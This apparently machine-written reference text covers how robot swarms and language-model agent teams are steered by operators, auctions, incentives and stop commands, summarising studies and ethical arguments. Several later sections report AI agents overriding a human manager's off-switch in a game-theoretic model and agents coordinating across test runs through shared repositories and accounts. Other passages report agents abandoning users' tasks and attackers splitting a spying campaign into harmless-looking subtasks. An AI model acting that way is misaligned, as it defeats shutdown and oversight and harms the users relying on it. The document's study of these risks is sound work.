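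A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that each react only to what is nearby. The best-known rules for this come from Craig Reynolds, who wrote them in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near the middle of the birds around it. No bird has a plan for the flock, but when one turns, its neighbours turn partway, then their neighbours do, and soon the whole flock has changed direction.

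*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, effort grows in proportion to their number, so an operator who has to spend five seconds a minute on each robot can manage twelve. If the robots have to work together, for example to push a box, and can't coordinate by themselves, effort grows faster than their number. If they do coordinate by themselves, the operator can mark a region to search, which takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand.

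### Addressing a group, a place, a leader or a rule

With selection control, the operator draws a box around some robots on a screen, as in a strategy video game, and orders them to adopt a behaviour such as spreading out or heading for a point. Those robots stay selected wherever they go until the operator makes a new selection.

A beacon is a virtual marker with a location, a range and a behaviour. Any robot that comes within range adopts the behaviour, and the beacon stays in place until the operator removes it. Beacons suit a job that every passing robot should do, such as going round an obstacle, while selecting robots suits a series of steps for one particular group.

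Robots obey both beacons and selection orders, although beacons may look like steering and selection like command. The operator gives a selection order to a chosen group of robots but uses a beacon to mark a place. A transmitter can broadcast the beacon's signal across the area, so the operator doesn't have to decide which robots will respond or even know where they are.

The least direct method is for the operator to change a parameter that all the robots share, such as the distance at which they start to repel each other. The same robots may mill about, circle or travel in parallel depending on how far each flocking rule reaches, and it's hard to predict which they will do. Kolling and colleagues found hardly any tests of this method with human operators.

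Finally, the operator can guide a few leaders and let their influence spread. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of spreading it. In one, each robot copies the leader, or a neighbour that is already following the leader. In the other, each robot takes the average speed and direction of its neighbours, without treating leaders differently. If a leader turns 90°, a nearby robot that copies it also turns 90°, but one that averages its own direction with those of the leader and three others that haven't turned will turn only 18° at first. Copying moved the swarm between goals more effectively, but averaging kept it better connected.

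Copying should also pass on sensing errors in full. If the robot misreads the leader's direction by 20°, copying gives it an error of 20° and averaging only 4°. In *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) found that sensing errors did more harm under copying, but in Amraii and colleagues' tests with human operators, the errors did equal harm under both methods.

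### Selection against beacons, and against doing nothing

Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012), in *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, compared selecting robots with placing beacons in a simulation. People carrying information appeared at random places on a map, about 75 of them in each five-minute mission. Robots collected the information, which decayed when no robot was near, by staying close. The 32 participants, mostly students, had 25 minutes of training, then ran seven missions with one of the two methods. They controlled 50 to 200 robots on five maps, four of which had obstacles.

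With 100 robots, selection scored 779 on average and beacons 627. A swarm without an operator, whose robots wandered at random and stopped when they came near a person, scored 847. On the four maps with obstacles, selection scored 719, beacons 590 and the swarm without an operator 695.

A fuller analysis by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), is less favorable to the operators. It gives the share of all available information that each swarm collected, and adds a swarm that only wandered. All the robots start out wandering, so this swarm shows what an operator would get by doing nothing.

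| Map | Selection | Beacons | Wandering only | Wandering, and stopping at people | Best automatic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Cluttered | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Cluttered, with rooms, unknown to the operator | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

On the first two maps, operators would have scored higher by doing nothing. On the other three, selecting robots scored slightly higher than doing nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapt well to complex environments, because operators' scores fell less than those of the simple swarms when obstacles appeared. However, the operators also started from a much lower score.

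The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators because their robots did not stop at people automatically. An operator would have needed about 225 actions per mission to imitate that behavior alone with beacons. Participants gave an average of 39 instructions with beacons and 56 with selection.

Selecting robots probably worked better than placing beacons because it was more precise. A selection order changed the behaviour of about 10 robots, compared with about 30 for a beacon, and scores tended to be lower when each beacon affected more robots. A beacon that the operator forgets also keeps affecting robots that happen to pass.

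The results suggest that beacons scale worse than selection, although Kolling and colleagues expected the opposite. With 50 robots, operators using beacons collected 39%, against 37% for those using selection. With 200, they collected 27% against 31%. The automatic swarms did about equally well at every size, so the larger swarms were no less capable but were harder to direct. Kolling and colleagues still think that trained operators could make beacons work in large swarms. The study can't settle this because its only experienced operators were two people who had helped build the system. The one using selection collected 60% in a single mission on the map with rooms and corridors, more than any automatic program averaged there, so skill may matter more than the table suggests.

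### Waiting for the swarm to settle

A new order can disturb a swarm that is still carrying out the previous one, so an operator may do better to wait before intervening again. This idea is called "neglect benevolence."

For example, suppose two robots are 2 metres apart and can sense each other up to 4 metres away. Both receive the order to go north, but each misjudges north by 30°, one to the left and one to the right. They move at half a metre per second, and the gap between them grows at the same rate. They compare directions and reach agreement after 3 seconds. Their flocking rules then draw them back together, but a new order brings the errors back.

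| Time | Operator who gives a second order after 2 seconds | Operator who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gap of 2 m | Gap of 2 m |
| 2 s | Gap of 3 m; second order, errors return | Gap of 3 m |
| 3 s | Gap of 3.5 m | Gap of 3.5 m; robots agree on a direction |
| 4 s | Gap of 4 m; the robots are about to lose each other | Gap shrinking |
| 6 s | Swarm split | Gap of 2 m; second order |
| 9 s | Swarm split | Gap of 3.5 m; robots agree again |

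In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person searched once without communication delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

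| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

When the delay made people wait, their swarms held together better, but they found fewer targets unless they had the predictions. In their 2015 survey, Kolling and colleagues describe the evidence more strongly, as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse.

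Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) give better evidence that waiting can improve the result. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, they prove mathematically that it can do so for a class of linear systems, and give a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. If a swarm is moving into one formation and the operator wants another, the swarm may get there sooner if the operator waits before ordering the change. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate the best moment, and do better when a display shows how far the robots have come towards agreement.

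### Priorities that feed into bids

In the foraging tests, robots could not influence which job they took. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) simulated a team in which language models set priorities and an auction assigned the jobs. Four defenders had to stop two or four intruders from entering a region within 40 seconds. Each defender bid to chase an intruder, guard a station or scout for unseen intruders, and the auction gave each task to only one defender. These bids only divided the work, whereas bids in the Minecraft swarm also determined how credit was shared.

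At the default settings, a defender's bid to chase an intruder is

bid = *m* × (1.2 + *p* × *U* × *O*) − cost,

where *U* is how urgent the intruder is, *O* is how likely the defender is to catch it in time, and the cost covers such things as distance and the risk of losing the defender. The language model can change *p* or *m*, depending on how much authority it has. It can also mark up to three preferred tasks, which adds 0.2 to each of their bids.

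At low authority, the model sets the priority *p* of each intruder to 0.5, 1 or 2 and chooses one of four preset weight sets. It can't remove a chase from the list, because the 1.2 remains whatever the priority. At high authority, it sets 12 weights itself and gives each intruder a multiplier *m* between 0 and 2, where 0 means ignoring the intruder. The multipliers can't add up to more than the number of known intruders, so raising one can lower the others.

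Suppose *U* × *O* is 0.8 for each of two intruders, A and B, so each chase is worth 2 before costs. The cost of reaching A is 0.4 for defender 1 and 0.3 for defender 2. The cost of reaching B is 0.2 for defender 1 and 0.5 for defender 2.

| | Bid for A | Bid for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1, equal multipliers | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Defender 2, equal multipliers | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Defender 1, after raising A | 2.27 | 1.13 |

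With equal multipliers, defender 1 chases B and defender 2 chases A. Suppose defender 1's model then raises the multiplier for A to 2 and leaves B at 1. The total of 3 is over the limit of 2, so the software scales the multipliers down to 1.33 and 0.67. Defender 1's bid for A rises and its bid for B falls, so it outbids defender 2 for A, and defender 2 takes B without being ordered to. The swap raises the total cost from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is an improvement only if there was a good reason to give A more weight.

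At low authority, giving A a priority of 2 would raise defender 1's bid for A to 2.4 and lead to the same swap, but defender 1's bid for B would stay at 1.8.

### How much to let the model decide

Ullah and colleagues compared the auction team, at low authority, with two other teams. In one, a commander's language model assigned every defender its task. In the other, defenders bid in the same way, but each took the task it had bid highest for, without an auction. All three teams ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. Intruders got through in 15% of the auction team's games, 32% of the commander team's and 29% of the no-auction team's.

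With a perfect network but no auction, at least two defenders were doing the same task in 68% of checks, compared with none when there was an auction. The commander avoided duplication, but only 16 of its 39,077 assignments were for scouting. This may be due more to the model than to central command. The bidding formula included the researchers' estimate of what scouting is worth, while the commander had to judge that for itself. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol as commander and a perfect network, intruders got through in 8 of 60 games, or 13%, close to the auction team's average.

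Giving the cheap model high authority raised the auction team's failure rate from 15% to 53%. It put too much weight on chasing known intruders and too little on searching for others. With the same authority, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 7 of 30 games with four intruders and a perfect network, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheap model. But this was no better than the cheap model at low authority, so letting the stronger model set every weight brought no benefit in this game. No team ran the auction on the default weights without a language model, so it is unclear how much the models' priorities contributed, even at low authority.

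### Delay, lost messages and a poor view

Central control also depends more on the network. The table shows how many percentage points each problem added to the share of games in which intruders got through.

| Problem | Commander | Auction | Bids without an auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Short radio range | +18 | −2 | +12 |
| One defender reports false positions | +12 | +5 | +3 |

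Only the commander's rise with short radio range is clearly larger than chance would explain. In that condition, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. A defender in the auction team that loses contact can still act on its own bids, though duplicated tasks reappeared in 27% of checks. The simulation also made all the teams look better than they should, because it paused while a model worked out its answer. That took about 2 seconds for the cheap model and 6 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a long time in a 40-second game.

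Human operators can control a swarm with limited information about it. In one experiment that the 2015 survey describes, people did as well when they saw only the swarm's centre and average direction as when they saw every robot. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014), in *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, likewise found that restricting the information sent back to operators did not hurt their performance. A summary is enough for moving a swarm around, as in these tasks, but selecting ten particular robots requires knowing where they are. Beacons should therefore have an advantage when contact is poor, but the foraging study didn't test this, because its operators could see every robot that was in contact with the base.

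### Agents that interpret the signal

A simple robot inside a beacon's range switches behaviour, but a language-model agent that reads a posted message may decide that the message doesn't apply to it. An operator can therefore at best estimate how many agents a message affects. The foraging result also depends partly on how slowly people work with a mouse. An AI operator could give 225 instructions in five minutes, though the cheap commander gave orders every second and still failed to scout.

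The advice to wait applies only partly to language-model agents. They don't need several rounds of averaging to agree on a direction, since one message may be enough, but a new instruction can still waste half-finished work. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, even constant intervention helped a team once the steering agent was trained, so the quality of an intervention may matter more than the wait before it.

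Agents that reason can also work from a goal alone. In James, Fernando and colleagues' *AnyGoal* (2026), simulated robots receive a description or picture of an object and use a shared map to choose where to look. Places close to another robot's choice get a lower score. One robot found the object in 41.9% of tasks, and two robots found it in 52.4%. *AnyGoal* did not compare these results with a search directed by an operator.

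Interpretation also introduces mistakes. Ullah and colleagues added birds and civilian drones to the game, with a picture of each object. A defender that hit one was lost. At low authority, a model that recognised a bird could lower the bird's priority but not rule out chasing it. GPT-6.1 Sol at high authority ignored all the birds and 91% of the civilian drones, and lost no defenders to them. But the same authority let it ignore intruders disguised as birds, which it did in 59% of its answers. Adding one sentence to warn that some intruders might be disguised as birds cut this to zero. The warning helped the cheap model less, and as commander that model still ignored 42% of the disguised intruders.

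## How much freedom a steered agent keeps, and who answers for the result

Ullah and colleagues could set exactly how much freedom their defenders' models had. Most steerers cannot do this. When they say their agents remain free, they usually mean only that nobody has forbidden anything. An agent's freedom also depends on what it loses by refusing and on whether it knows somebody is trying to influence it.

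| Influence | What the agent can still do | What refusing costs | Does the agent know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta's discount for off-peak charging | Charge at any hour | 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour | Yes |
| A promise of 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone | Hunt stag or hare | 1 if the other hunter chooses stag, 0.1 if hare | Yes |
| A lead whose decisions the agent has orders to follow | Change any job | Disobeying its own user | Yes |
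| Search results that silently leave out some shops | Buy from any shop it finds | It has no way to refuse | No |

These questions assume that the agent had aims before anyone tried to steer it. They make little sense for agents trained on difference rewards, because their aims came from the reward.

### The software and the person behind it

Even a thermostat is autonomous by Wooldridge's definition, but overriding one does not wrong it. A household does lose something it cares about when it wakes up in a cold room or finds the car uncharged before work. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have interests of their own, so for now it is safer to protect the freedom of the household, which clearly has interests.

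An agent's autonomy and its owner's can move in opposite directions. Managed charging in Alberta took nearly every decision away from the car, but the owner could take back control by pressing a button. The Mythos 5 agents that abandoned their users' tasks after losing a contest had plenty of autonomy and used it against their users' interests. A network's promise to leave agents free therefore guarantees very little to their owners.

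It may also be unclear whose freedom an agent ought to protect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour. It treats deciding whose claim comes first as partly a governance choice that engineers can't settle alone. If a network pays the operator to accept interruptions, the operator has agreed to them, but the user whose work stops halfway may never have heard of the arrangement.

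### Offers, threats and strings

The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) distinguishes offers from threats by comparing a proposal's consequences with the normal course of events. An offer makes complying better than that baseline, and a threat makes refusing worse. A rational person is usually glad to receive an offer and would rather not receive a threat.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what it is compared with, and the right comparison can be hard to choose. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggests that when the two standards conflict, the right one may be whichever the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the second, which would make the proposal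 a threat.

By this test, the promise of 3.1 in the stag hunt is an offer, even though we can predict that hunters who care only about the payoffs will accept it. The steerer hasn't forced anyone, because a hunter with a principled objection to killing stags can still choose hare and get 3, as before.

The promise that leads both hunters to choose hare is harder to classify. By itself, it only adds to what a hunter can earn. But if the two would otherwise have hunted stag together, each ends up with 3 instead of 4 and collects nothing from the steerer. Both would rather the steerer had never made the promise, which is how people normally feel about threats. A test for one person facing one proposal can miss the harm a steerer does by making attractive offers to several people at once.

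A ranking that decides access to work puts more pressure on agents than a payment does, because agents that refuse fall behind everyone who accepts and can end up worse off without being fined. An agent that refuses an outside payment can stay where it was. On the ten-hour machine, A gets 5 hours under the order B, A, C. The owner then moves agents that hand over their activity logs ahead of those that don't. If B and C agree and A refuses, B takes 5 hours, C takes 4 and A gets the remaining hour. A's principal loses 8 units of value, although the owner described the policy as a reward for sharing.

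Even a clear offer may be objectionable. In *Strings Attached* (2012), the political theorist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, so the agreement of both sides doesn't settle whether an incentive is legitimate, just as it doesn't for a bribe. Grant asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and what it does to their character. The machine's owner might need the logs to find out why the machine keeps crashing, or might want to sell them. A loses the same 4 hours either way, but an owner who wants to sell the logs is using control of the machine to get something unrelated to running it.

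A hidden signal is neither an offer nor a threat, because nobody has made a proposal. An assistant whose search results leave out some shops detects no pressure, and may report without lying that it found its user the best price. Telling the assistant wouldn't be enough to fix this. If a shop pays the assistant's operator a commission and only the assistant is told, the user whose money is being spent still doesn't know.

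The best reply to these worries is that a public signal people can refuse still differs from an order, even when refusing is expensive. A driver with an early flight can pay a little more to charge right away, but would need an exception to an order. Because the price is public, people who dislike it can also compare it with others, complain about it or leave, as some of the Alberta drivers did.

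I would accept this reply for the Alberta discount, but it gets weaker as refusal becomes more costly or more troublesome.

Burlig and colleagues suggest enrolling fast chargers by default. The enrolment would be public and people could refuse it, but it would rely on inertia. That may be acceptable when little is at stake, but it would be a poor way to get consent to something people would refuse if they thought about it.

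### Goals and commands in AIvilization

AIvilization, a simulated society open to the public since August 2025, lets users both steer and command language-model agents. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that study, work, trade, eat and sleep.

When a user sets a long-term goal, the agent stores it in long-term memory, and the planner divides it into parallel branches, such as education, production, trading and social life. The goal affects how much weight each branch gets, which task comes next and what the agent gives up when branches compete for time or money. It continues to guide the agent through many rounds of planning without further messages from the user.

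An immediate command, such as buying a commodity or going to sleep, skips most of this. A small local planner turns the command into a series of actions, and a simulator checks whether they are feasible. The agent records the result in short-term memory. Users can also chat with an agent, which triggers no action but may change how it interprets its experiences.

The platform's rules limit commands as well as goals. A user can't order a penniless agent to buy something, and the simulator may insert a meal or a nap before a shift. In a controlled test where the agents' only goal was to make computer chips efficiently, the simulator changed every plan they proposed, and the typical approved plan was more than five times as long as the original.

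Repeated commands can also gradually change an agent's stored habits, preferences and values, because Fan and colleagues designed the memory to allow it. Grant's question about character therefore applies fairly literally here. A goal changes the agent more deeply from the start, because it replaces what the agent is trying to achieve and leaves it free to choose only how, whereas a command to sleep leaves its ambitions alone. Among people, changing what somebody wants can be more intrusive than telling them what to do. Here it is harmless as long as the agent's own user sets the goal. It would no longer be harmless if the network's operator could write goals into the memory of other people's agents.

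The measured effects of users' messages are small. Each agent has a written portrait of its beliefs, values, mood and habits, and Fan and colleagues compared successive versions on a scale from 0 (the same wording) to 1 (nothing in common). The average change was about 0.76. When users had sent eight or more messages since the last version, the change was larger by 0.0084, or about 1%. Daily prompts had a statistically clear effect and chat did not, but the estimate for chat was slightly higher, so the data don't show that goals change agents more than conversation does. Users also chose when to write, perhaps when something was already happening to their agents, so the messages may not have caused the extra change. These comparisons also don't measure whether the agents did what their users wanted.

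### Keeping a stop command

Steering works poorly once serious harm is under way. An agent facing a high penalty for leaking medical records can still leak them and accept the penalty, and a new priority order has no effect until the agents next check it. Weitzman's analysis supports this, since fixing a quantity works better than setting a price when losses rise steeply, and here the right quantity is zero. So even a steerer who relies on signals every day has reason to keep a command that stops the work.

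Microsoft AI's September 2026 draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company intends it to guide model development from 2027.

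A corrigible agent lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes this from submissiveness, which means following anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. The difference matters for stop commands, because if an agent running a hospital's systems stops for anyone, an intruder could halt them. According to the paper, nobody has yet solved the problem of designing agents that obey only legitimate authority and still refuse to take part in misuse.

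Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible in a group. They start from an older model in which a single agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block the action. Only the human knows what the action is worth. Waiting protects the agent from doing harm by mistake, but the human sometimes chooses wrongly. At the error rate in the example below, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.

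If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it prefers to wait as long as

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*),

where *β* is larger the more error-prone the human is. An agent that is confident enough would rather act than risk a mistaken refusal.

In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other campaign were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

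| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Agent 1 has no reason to switch back to waiting, which would now give it −0.18. Both agents override the manager, although they share a boss and a goal. Each does so to avoid the risk that, if it waits, the manager will run only the other campaign.

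The formula shows why agents that would wait if they acted alone don't wait here. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's campaign changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects a gain of 0.384, and the variance is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. Sharing the budget reduces agent 1's uncertainty by more than it reduces the expected gain.

The problem disappears if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, however many agents there are. A small departure from that sum can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would value launching at 0.55 and stop waiting. The problem would also disappear if the manager never made mistakes, because waiting could then never do worse than launching.

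The incentive to move first can be stronger when agents have different principals. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. A side whose system waits while the other acts gets only 2, so if either side expects the other to act, it will act too.

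These agents can override the person in charge, and they wait only when they expect to gain by waiting. A model that accepted shutdown regardless of what it expected to gain, which seems to be the aim of Microsoft's draft, would wait in every cell of the table. So would an agent whose infrastructure made overriding impossible, as AIGrid's enforcement layer is meant to do. The proof is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on an agent's uncertainty to make it obedient.

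But training may not reliably produce such models, and a stop command has to reach the whole group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cybersecurity tests in which Mythos 5 agents coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Shutting down one agent might have left its messages and accounts available to the rest.

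### When ignoring the warning pays

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that good agents and good orders are not enough if the surroundings reward bad behaviour. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio call to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, but the other ten come home with a full catch, so fewer boats turn back the next time. Bariach and Law still consider aligning individual models essential, but they want people to invest just as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

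The harbour needs both the fine and the radio call. A fine can't call back a boat that is already among the whales, and the radio call will lose its force if ignoring it keeps paying. If a day's catch is worth 1,000 and the harbourmaster catches one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 5,000 before the average captain who cares only about money turns back. A steerer can likewise use incentives to keep a stop command working. Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but suggest rewards instead of fines, given to agents that coordinate on waiting.

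Other researchers have moved in the same direction. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that people can no longer treat alignment as a property of an isolated model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose auctions to divide resources fairly among agents, and warn that without deliberate design, a vast agent economy is likely to emerge and spill over into the human one. These arguments and designs have been tested much less than the electricity tariffs.

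They also leave open who should set the conditions. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms, but would prefer several institutions with different powers.

### Who answers when nobody gave an order

It is harder to trace responsibility for harm when agents follow a signal, such as a goal or an incentive, than when they follow an order from an identifiable person, because the harm can result from thousands of individually reasonable choices that nobody involved ordered.

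*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who is in a position to act. Under singular governance, the one organisation in charge can act. Under federated governance, the intermediate case, several organisations bring their agents into a shared marketplace with agreed rules, and none can correct the whole system alone. In open environments, there are some risks that no existing actor is in a position to address.

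People who are able to act aren't necessarily to blame, and the tiers don't settle legal liability, but it is hard to hold people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. By that standard, an electricity company is responsible if its cheap hours create a new peak at ten in the evening that overloads a transformer. It chose the price, could have known that drivers would all start charging when the price fell, and could have staggered the hours. No driver could see the others' plans. A driver who tampers with the meter to get the discount is responsible for the fraud, though the company shares some of the blame if it made cheating easy and never checked.

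Blaming the agents themselves makes little sense. The Gradient Institute says it doesn't mean to imply moral agency when it describes agents as negotiating or colluding. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was simple because it involved one company with one chatbot on its own website.

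A steerer who intended a result is still responsible for it after splitting the order into smaller tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. No single task had to reveal the plan, but the hackers are as responsible as if they had ordered the whole operation at once.

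When nobody intended the harm, one proposal is to treat the group itself as an agent, as people already do with companies. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, discuss this with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the concept of group agency. They point out that laws deal with individuals or organisations, and a swarm is not obviously either. A company has assets to pay damages and directors a court can find. A swarm whose members belong to forty owners has neither, unless somebody requires the owners to set up a common fund and name a representative before their agents may join.

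Baronchelli asks whether an injured person can reach somebody with the authority to put the harm right. In a federated marketplace, the organisations could agree on such a person in advance and record every price and priority they set. But in an open environment, a harmful price may have emerged from the agents' own trades, in which case the injured person would find no steerer to complain to, even with a complete record.

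## How to tell whether steering worked

A complete record of prices and priorities shows which signals the agents received, but not whether they changed anything. Agents that put urgent work first after receiving a priority order might have done so anyway. A tester can find out only by running the same agents on the same work under several arrangements.

### The groups a fair test needs

A test of steering should compare four groups: one that works without the signal, one that receives it, one that receives commands, and one in which everyone has the information behind the signal but nobody has authority. The last group is needed because information alone may be enough. On the ten-hour machine, agents that share a goal reach the best total of 25 as soon as they know what everybody's hours are worth. A steerer who published those values together with a priority order could easily credit the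 order for a result the information produced.

The groups also need equal computing budgets, as in Kim and colleagues' tests. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the apparent advantage of agent teams comes largely from using more computing power, with some important exceptions. If a steering agent reads every message, the computing it uses should count toward the steered group's budget.

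Every group should have the same objective too. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget tests, every lead had a new objective, whether it controlled the jobs or only advised, so the tests can't show what a lead's authority achieves without a new objective. Suppose a team scores 40 with neither a new objective nor a lead with authority, 60 with the objective alone, 45 with authority alone and 75 with both. The objective adds 20 points, authority adds 5, and combining them adds another 10. A tester who compared only the first and last conditions would see a gain of 35 and might attribute all of it to authority.

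Larger teams can behave differently, so the teams being compared should be the same size. If a lead joins a team of four, the comparison team should also get a fifth agent, with no special role.

### A yardstick for steering

The following yardstick is this reference's own:

score = (steered − unsteered) / (commanded − unsteered).

Each term is the total value the group produces under that arrangement. A score of 0 means the signal made no difference to the total, and 1 means steering did as well as command. Suppose agents sharing the ten-hour machine split the time equally when they have no signal and produce 20, while command produces 25.

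| Arrangement | Total value | Share of the best total | Score | Fairness of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, equal split | 20 | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Command | 25 | 100% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Priority order B, A, C | 25 | 100% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Price of 1.5 per hour | 24 to 25 | 96–100% | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Price of 2.1 per hour | 15 | 60% | −1 | 0.33 |

The price of 2.1 scores −1 because it does as much harm as command does good. A bad signal can be worse than none, which the 60% in the third column doesn't show. The yardstick also works without knowing the best possible total. Paliskara and colleagues could calculate that total by checking every combination of jobs, but this is rarely possible outside a small simulation.

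The score depends heavily on the comparison groups. In the hardest software-release scenario, the priority order raised the Opus 5 team from 65% to 97%, while the coordinator reached 79%. The score is (97 − 65)/(79 − 65), or 2.3. Sonnet 5's score is 0.5. A score above 1 can mean that steering beat good commands or that the commands were poor, and here nobody had told the coordinator the priority order. Because the coordinator beat the unsteered team by only 14 points, chance variation can also change the score a lot. If the steered Opus 5 team's average fell by 20 points, its score would drop to 0.9.

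The formula fails when command is no better than leaving the agents alone. Suppose B finishes after 3 hours. The command then produces 19, and so does the equal split if nobody uses B's spare time. The priority order produces 22, the best result, but it can't be scored because the formula divides by zero. On the open map in the robot foraging study, robots that only wandered collected 64% of the information, compared with 49% under selection orders and 38% with beacons. If we count selection as command and beacons as steering, beacons score 1.7 despite doing worst, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The score is useful only when command clearly beats no signal, and a tester should always publish the three totals with it.

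### What the total leaves out

Payments don't reduce the total value, but they change who gets it. At a price of 1.5, A and B together pay the machine's owner 15 for the ten hours, so the users keep 9 or 10, compared with 20 under the free equal split. This price is a success by the yardstick, yet the users as a group are worse off unless the owner returns the money. A test report should include what each side pays and the computing and staff time that the signals require.

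A test of steering should also report how long the agents take to settle. In the LLM Economist, the planner did much worse when a tax year ended before the workers had finished adjusting. A short test of a price or tax may measure only how agents behave while they are still adjusting to it.

The last column of the table measures fairness with the Jain index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. If *n* users receive the amounts *xᵢ*, the index is

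*J* = (Σ*xᵢ*)² / (*n* × Σ*xᵢ*²).

Suppose two agents share ten hours. If each gets 5, the index is 10²/(2 × (25 + 25)) = 1. If one gets 8 and the other 2, it is 100/(2 × 68) = 0.74, and if one gets everything, it is 100/200 = 0.5. When *k* of *n* agents get equal shares and the rest get nothing, the index is *k*/*n*. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.5 for two agents and 0.25 for four, so it is misleading to compare the index between groups of different sizes.

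The tester still has to decide what to equalise, such as hours, the value of finished work or the fraction of its request that each agent received. If one user has paid twice as much as another, Jain, Chiu and Hawe divide each user's amount by what that user is entitled to. The index then reaches 1 when the first user gets two thirds of the total.

A fairness score means little without the group's total result. In the GovSim resource-sharing test, groups running on Llama 3 70B ruined the shared resource in the first month of every run, yet they scored 91% for equality, close to the best model's 94%. Paliskara and colleagues used a different formula, the Jain index, for their four-user budget scenarios and found that Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. They had to exclude runs in which no user got anything, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero,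 so a team's worst runs don't lower its fairness score. They also sensibly show the index of the best plan, since that plan is uneven too.

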